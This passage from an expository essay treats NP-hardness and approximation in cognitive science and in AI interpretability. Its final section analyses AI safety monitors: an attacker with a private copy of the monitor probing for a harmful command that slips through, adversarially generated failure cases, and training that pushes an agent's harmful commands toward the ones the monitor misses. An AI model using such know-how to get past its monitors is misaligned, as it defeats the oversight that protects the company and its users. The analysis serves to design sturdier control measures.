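But there are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so a heuristic can make far more than a polynomial number of errors and still be right on nearly all of them. The last row relies on padding. Suppose each formula of m bits must be followed by m² extra 1s, and the answer is "no" for any string not in this form. The padded problem is still NP-complete, because adding the 1s takes little time. For m = 100, a complete string has 10,100 bits. A program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰¹⁰⁰ strings of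 that length, or at most one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Yet the program is useless, because it is wrong about every satisfiable formula.

A low error rate over all possible inputs may therefore mean very little, and so may a high one. Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that SAT solvers succeed in industry even though they take exponential time on random formulas with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. They suggest that industrial formulas are easier because they are repetitive. For instance, an airline's schedule has many routes but few types of aircraft, so a short program could generate the whole formula. Repetition can't be the full explanation, because the formulas about fitting pigeons into holes are just as repetitive and are still too hard for standard solvers.

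### Close to the right answer, or nearly as good

The second lemma is about heuristics that are never more than slightly wrong. Suppose a heuristic for Thagard's theory always returned a division of 100 propositions that differed from the most coherent one on at most three of them. Only 166,751 divisions are that close to the heuristic's output. A program could calculate the coherence of each and keep the best, which would be the exact answer. For n propositions and a fixed distance c, the number of divisions to check grows only about as fast as nᶜ, so the whole procedure would take polynomial time.

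The lemma applies to any NP-hard function whose nearby outputs a program can list and compare quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues call such functions neighbourhood-searchable and think that many or all NP-hard functions have this property for natural measures of distance. But the allowed distance has to stay fixed as inputs grow. If a heuristic got 3% of the propositions wrong, it would make 30 errors in 1,000, and there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose which 30, far too many for the search that proves the lemma.

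*Hamming Approximation of NP Witnesses* (Sheldon and Young, 2012) measures how many of a solution's n bits an algorithm gets wrong. Random guessing gets about half of them wrong. The paper proves that, for many well-known NP-complete problems and any fixed ε > 0, no fast algorithm can guarantee at most n/2 − n^ε wrong bits unless P = NP. For a million bits and ε = 1/2, this is 499,000 wrong bits, compared with about 500,000 for random guessing.

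They also give a simple argument that no fast method can reliably get even one variable right, although a guess can easily get half of them right. Suppose a fast method could always name one variable in a satisfiable formula and a value it has in some satisfying assignment. You could fix that variable, simplify the formula and repeat until you had a full satisfying assignment.

These results limit only how closely an answer can resemble a solution, and its score is often much easier to improve. In MAX-3SAT, each clause has three different variables, and the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause is false under only one of the eight combinations of values for its variables, so a random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

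An answer can score well and still be entirely wrong. With three variables a, b and c, you can write eight different clauses that use all three. If you leave out "not a or not b or not c", the only assignment that satisfies the other seven makes every variable true. Making every variable false satisfies six of the seven, so it scores 86% with every value wrong. An answer can also be almost entirely right and still fail, like a password with one wrong character.

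Kwisthout and van Rooij's *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* distinguishes approximation in value, meaning a good score, from approximation in structure, meaning resemblance to the best answer. A third kind is an answer that is very likely to be exactly right. Results for one kind don't carry over to the others, and within each kind some problems are easier to approximate than others. Fast algorithms for Knapsack can get within any chosen percentage of the best value, but no fast algorithm for finding the largest clique can guarantee a useful fraction of the best size unless P = NP.

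Sheldon and Young give an example where the difference matters. Doctors might want to reconstruct the inside of an object from X-ray images taken at several angles. A reconstruction can closely match the images but have a very different internal structure from the real object, so a good match isn't enough to show what is inside.

Interpretability researchers face the same choice. In the toy network described earlier, unit 1 alone reproduces the output, and so do units 2 and 4 together. The second circuit is only one unit larger than the smallest, but they share no units. Either would work as a short description of the network's behaviour, but either could mislead an engineer who wanted to know which units to repair.

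### Using several heuristics together

A psychologist might propose that people have a set of heuristics and that, for each input, at least one of them gives the right answer. For yes/no problems, "always answer yes" and "always answer no" form such a set, and both are very fast, but the difficulty is knowing which one is right for a given input.

The third lemma generalises this. If a finite set of fast heuristics covers every input to an NP-hard function, no fast procedure can always pick out the right answer from their outputs. Otherwise you could run all the heuristics, apply the procedure, and have a fast exact algorithm. When the outputs are easy to check, as with assignments that are supposed to satisfy a formula, a fast procedure can pick out a right one, so no finite set of fast heuristics can cover every input.

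A mixture of heuristics can do better than any one of them without contradicting the lemma. According to Hemaspaandra and Williams, the best SAT solvers in 2012 were collections of other solvers, with a program trained to recognise particular kinds of formula and pass each to a suitable solver. Such a program can be useful even if it sometimes chooses badly, but if P ≠ NP, it cannot make the collection both fast and right on every formula.

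### Bayesian inference and sampling

Psychologists who think that people reason with probabilities have relied heavily on approximation. In one of their standard models, the mind finds the most probable explanation of what it observes. Suppose a mechanic knows 30 possible faults and how each affects a car's sounds and warning lights. The mechanic must find the most probable combination of faults given the evidence, out of more than a billion possible combinations.

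Finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard in general. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that it is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest. The same is true of finding one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

Modellers find that approximate algorithms often run fast and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues say this is because the algorithms do well on only some of the inputs that the theory allows, and they recommend finding out which ones. For example, the most probable explanation is easy to compute exactly if the network of causes and effects has a small treewidth, which roughly means that its connections are mostly local. Restricting the theory to such inputs makes it tractable without giving up exactness.

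Advocates of sampling reply that the mind doesn't need to work through all the possibilities, because a few random ones may be enough. Kwisthout and van Rooij examine a case where this can be true. A reasoner wants the explanation that is the most probable one in the largest number of possible worlds, where a world is one way of filling in everything the reasoner can't observe. The reasoner picks a world at random, finds the most probable explanation in it, repeats this several times, and chooses the explanation that came up most often.

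If one explanation wins in 90% of worlds and a single rival wins in the rest, a majority vote over 11 randomly sampled worlds picks the wrong one only about once in 3,400 votes. But 50 unobserved yes/no facts give about 10¹⁵ worlds, and one explanation might win in only two more worlds than its rival. Identifying the winner reliably would then take on the order of 10³⁰ samples, far more than checking every world once.

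Kwisthout and van Rooij prove that the sampling method is fast and reliable if three quantities are small: the treewidth, the number of values each variable can take, and the chance that two random worlds have different best explanations. They give indirect evidence that treewidth is small in human reasoning, since simpler networks help a learner avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. They know of no study confirming that the third quantity is small, though some theoretical work suggests it is. More generally, they ask anyone who says that approximation makes a model tractable to specify the kind of approximation and the quantities that must be small, prove that the model is tractable under those conditions, and give evidence that the quantities are small in practice.

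### Acting "as if" one computed the answer

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford defend intractable theories in another way, saying that the optimal function is a tool for the theorist and need not be part of the mind. Aerodynamics helps explain why birds can fly, but birds don't know any aerodynamics, and the difficulty of aerodynamic calculations doesn't stop them from flying. In the same way, people might act as if they had calculated the best response without calculating it.

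Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things this could mean:

- **The mind doesn't compute the function but produces its outputs physically.** People have claimed that soap bubbles and folding proteins solve NP-hard problems quickly, but these claims have not held up.
- **The mind computes it unconsciously, perhaps with a neural network.** This is still an algorithm, so the hardness proof applies to it.
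- **Evolution or learning did the work in advance.** This could work for a fixed list of situations, but people understand endless new sentences and scenes, and nothing could have stored an answer for each.
- **The mind uses a heuristic.** This brings back the two incompatible predictions.
- **The mind approximates the function.** Many intractable functions are just as hard to approximate, so someone who says this has to prove it for the function in question.

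They accept a sixth meaning, in which people might compute a tractable function that agrees with the optimal one in ordinary circumstances and differs from it elsewhere, much as birds fly well in ordinary weather but not in a violent storm. People would then appear to compute the optimal function. The two functions must still differ on infinitely many inputs outside the normal range, by the same reasoning as in the first lemma.

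This is fairly close to what Chater and Oaksford wanted. If they claim only that behaviour resembles the optimum in familiar conditions, a hardness proof doesn't refute them. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that an intractable function can be useful as a working hypothesis, but they insist that somebody must eventually say which conditions count as normal and show that the function is tractable there.

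Supporters of resource rationality avoid the inconsistency more directly. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, accept that exact solutions to the problems people face are often intractable. Their standard, borrowed from AI research, is a program that performs at least as well as any other program the same hardware could run. Such a program is feasible by definition. Its mistakes don't count against the theory, which is supposed to predict them, and Lieder and Griffiths use the theory to explain many known biases in human judgement.

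None of the three lemmas refutes this theory, since it doesn't say that people compute the intractable function. The remaining objection, from Rich and colleagues, is that evolution would have had to find the program. The best program that fits on some hardware also meets the definition even if it does badly at the task. This is a problem for a developer who needs a reliable safety check, though not for a psychologist, since people do some things badly.

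### What changes for an engineer

The argument about incompatible predictions doesn't apply to engineering, because an engineer isn't trying to explain how an existing system computes f. If a heuristic computes a different function that does the job, the engineer can use it.

The inputs on which the two functions differ still matter to a safety engineer because the check may fail on them, whereas a psychologist would use them to test a theory. A check that answers "don't know" instead of guessing is safer, but Hemaspaandra and Williams note that the same limits apply to it. If its "don't know" answers were as rare as the errors in the first three rows of the table, the same unlikely consequences would follow.

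Adolfi and colleagues asked whether any of five kinds of approximation makes circuits easier to find. An instance of this problem is a network together with the behaviour that a researcher wants to explain.

| Kind of approximation | What a researcher would get |
|---|---|
| Additive | A circuit at most c units larger than the smallest, for some fixed c |
| Multiplicative scheme | A circuit at most 10%, 1% or any other chosen percentage larger, with more computing time for smaller percentages |
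| Few errors | A program that is always fast, and right on all but a small number of instances |
| Probably right | A program that is always fast, and right on each instance with high probability |
| Probably fast | A program that is always right, and fast with high probability |

They proved, under standard assumptions, that none of these is possible in polynomial time for the smallest sufficient circuit, the smallest necessary circuit, or the smallest sets of units to remove, patch or hold at a fixed value to change the output. These results hold both for given inputs and for all inputs. Whether the robustness question can be approximated is still open.

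Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen end, helps show that hardness can rule out some approximations and leave others possible. Suppose a fast method always found a cover at most five points larger than the smallest. If you ran it on six separate copies of the same instance together, at least one copy would have no extra points, so its cover would be the smallest possible. So if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a cover within a fixed number of points of the smallest. Theorists have also ruled out a scheme that gets within any chosen percentage of the smallest, however small. But a weaker guarantee is possible with a very simple method, which picks a line with no chosen end, chooses both ends, and repeats until every line is covered. Any cover must include at least one of the two ends, so the result is at most twice as large as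 the smallest cover.

Ruling out both kinds of size guarantee therefore doesn't by itself rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most twice, or ten times, as large as the smallest, and twice would be good enough for many purposes. The "few errors" result is also weaker than its name suggests. "Few" refers to a count like those in the first table, so a program that failed on 1% of networks would not contradict the result.

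### How well circuit-finding programs do

Conmy and colleagues tested their program for automated circuit discovery on behaviours that people had already traced by hand. One was the smallest GPT-2 model's ability to complete a date range with a later year. The program selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and the earlier researchers had found all 68. This agreement doesn't show that a circuit is the smallest possible or that it works on other inputs.

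Experiments with verifiers give a stricter test, though only on small image networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also tested whether circuits stay faithful when the units outside them take different values. Circuits chosen by setting those units to zero stayed faithful over the whole permitted range of values in 38% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset. Using average values gave 33% to 63%. Circuits chosen with a verifier stayed faithful in every case and were about the same size. Finding one took between three and 90 minutes, whereas the simpler methods took a fraction of a second.

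The same work includes a way to find out how close a circuit is to the smallest faithful one. It uses blocking sets, which are groups of units from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Suppose a search has found the blocking sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Any faithful circuit then needs at least three units, so if a simple heuristic has found one with three, it is as small as possible. This reasoning requires a faithfulness test that a faithful circuit still passes when units are added.

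In some runs, a simple one-at-a-time search found a circuit exactly as small as this lower limit. This proved that the heuristic had found the smallest possible circuit, even though no fast method can guarantee doing so for every network. Calculating the limit is itself NP-hard, but existing solvers often handle it well. To save time, the researchers looked only for blocking sets of up to three units, which can make the limit too low but never too high.

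Researchers have no comparable test for large language models. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace a circuit for one prompt through a trained replacement of the kind described earlier. Its researchers wrote in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model does. This success rate reflects the replacement's errors and the researchers' judgement, so it doesn't measure how hard the search is. It is high enough for someone who wants to discover some of the mechanisms in a model, but an auditor who has to explain one particular suspicious answer would probably fail.

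### A monitor that misses 1%

How much a heuristic's errors matter also depends on who chooses the inputs. *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic's error rate relative to a stated distribution of inputs, so the same program can have a different error rate under a different distribution.

Suppose an AI agent runs commands on a company's servers, and a monitor blocks commands that look harmful. In a test with 10,000 harmful commands, the monitor misses 100, or 1%. If harmful commands in real use are like those in the test, and the monitor's mistakes are independent, an attack that needs three such commands will get past it about once in a million tries.

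Suppose an attacker has a copy of the monitor and can try out commands in private. Each new harmful command has a 1% chance of getting through, so the attacker has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works within 500 tries. The attacker then uses only that command, and if the monitor always responds to it the same way, it misses 100% of the attacker's commands. Halving the test error to 0.5% would only double the number of tries needed. Keeping the monitor secret would help more. An attacker without a copy has to try commands on the real system, and if the company shuts the agent down at the first alarm, the chance of getting even one harmful command through is 1%.

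In 2005 Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved that if P ≠ NP, then for any fast program that tries to solve SAT, another fast program can produce formulas that the first one gets wrong. Their method is to write "there is a satisfiable formula of length n that this program fails to solve" as a formula and give it to the program. If the program finds a satisfying assignment, that assignment describes a formula it can't solve. If it finds none although the statement is true, it has failed on the formula it was given. The method works for infinitely many lengths n but not necessarily for all of them, and it takes more computing time than the program it defeats. The result is about SAT solvers, but if a monitor has to detect an NP-hard property, someone with more computing power may be able to find its mistakes in a similar way.

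Selection can also happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent would issue 10,000 harmful commands, of which the monitor would flag 9,900 and miss 100. A developer then trains the agent to avoid commands that the monitor flags. If training removes 99% of the flagged commands and has no effect on the others, 99 flagged and 100 missed commands remain. The agent is much safer, with 199 harmful commands instead of 10,000, but the monitor now misses about half of them. A developer who still assumed a 1% miss rate would conclude from the 99 alarms that only one harmful command had got through.

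A second monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. If it also misses 1%, independently of the first, and the developer has kept its verdicts out of the training, it should miss only about two of the 199 remaining commands. The company can block a command when either monitor flags it, without having to decide which is right, but this adds false alarms. If both monitors fail on the same commands, perhaps because they learned from the same examples, the second will miss the same 100.
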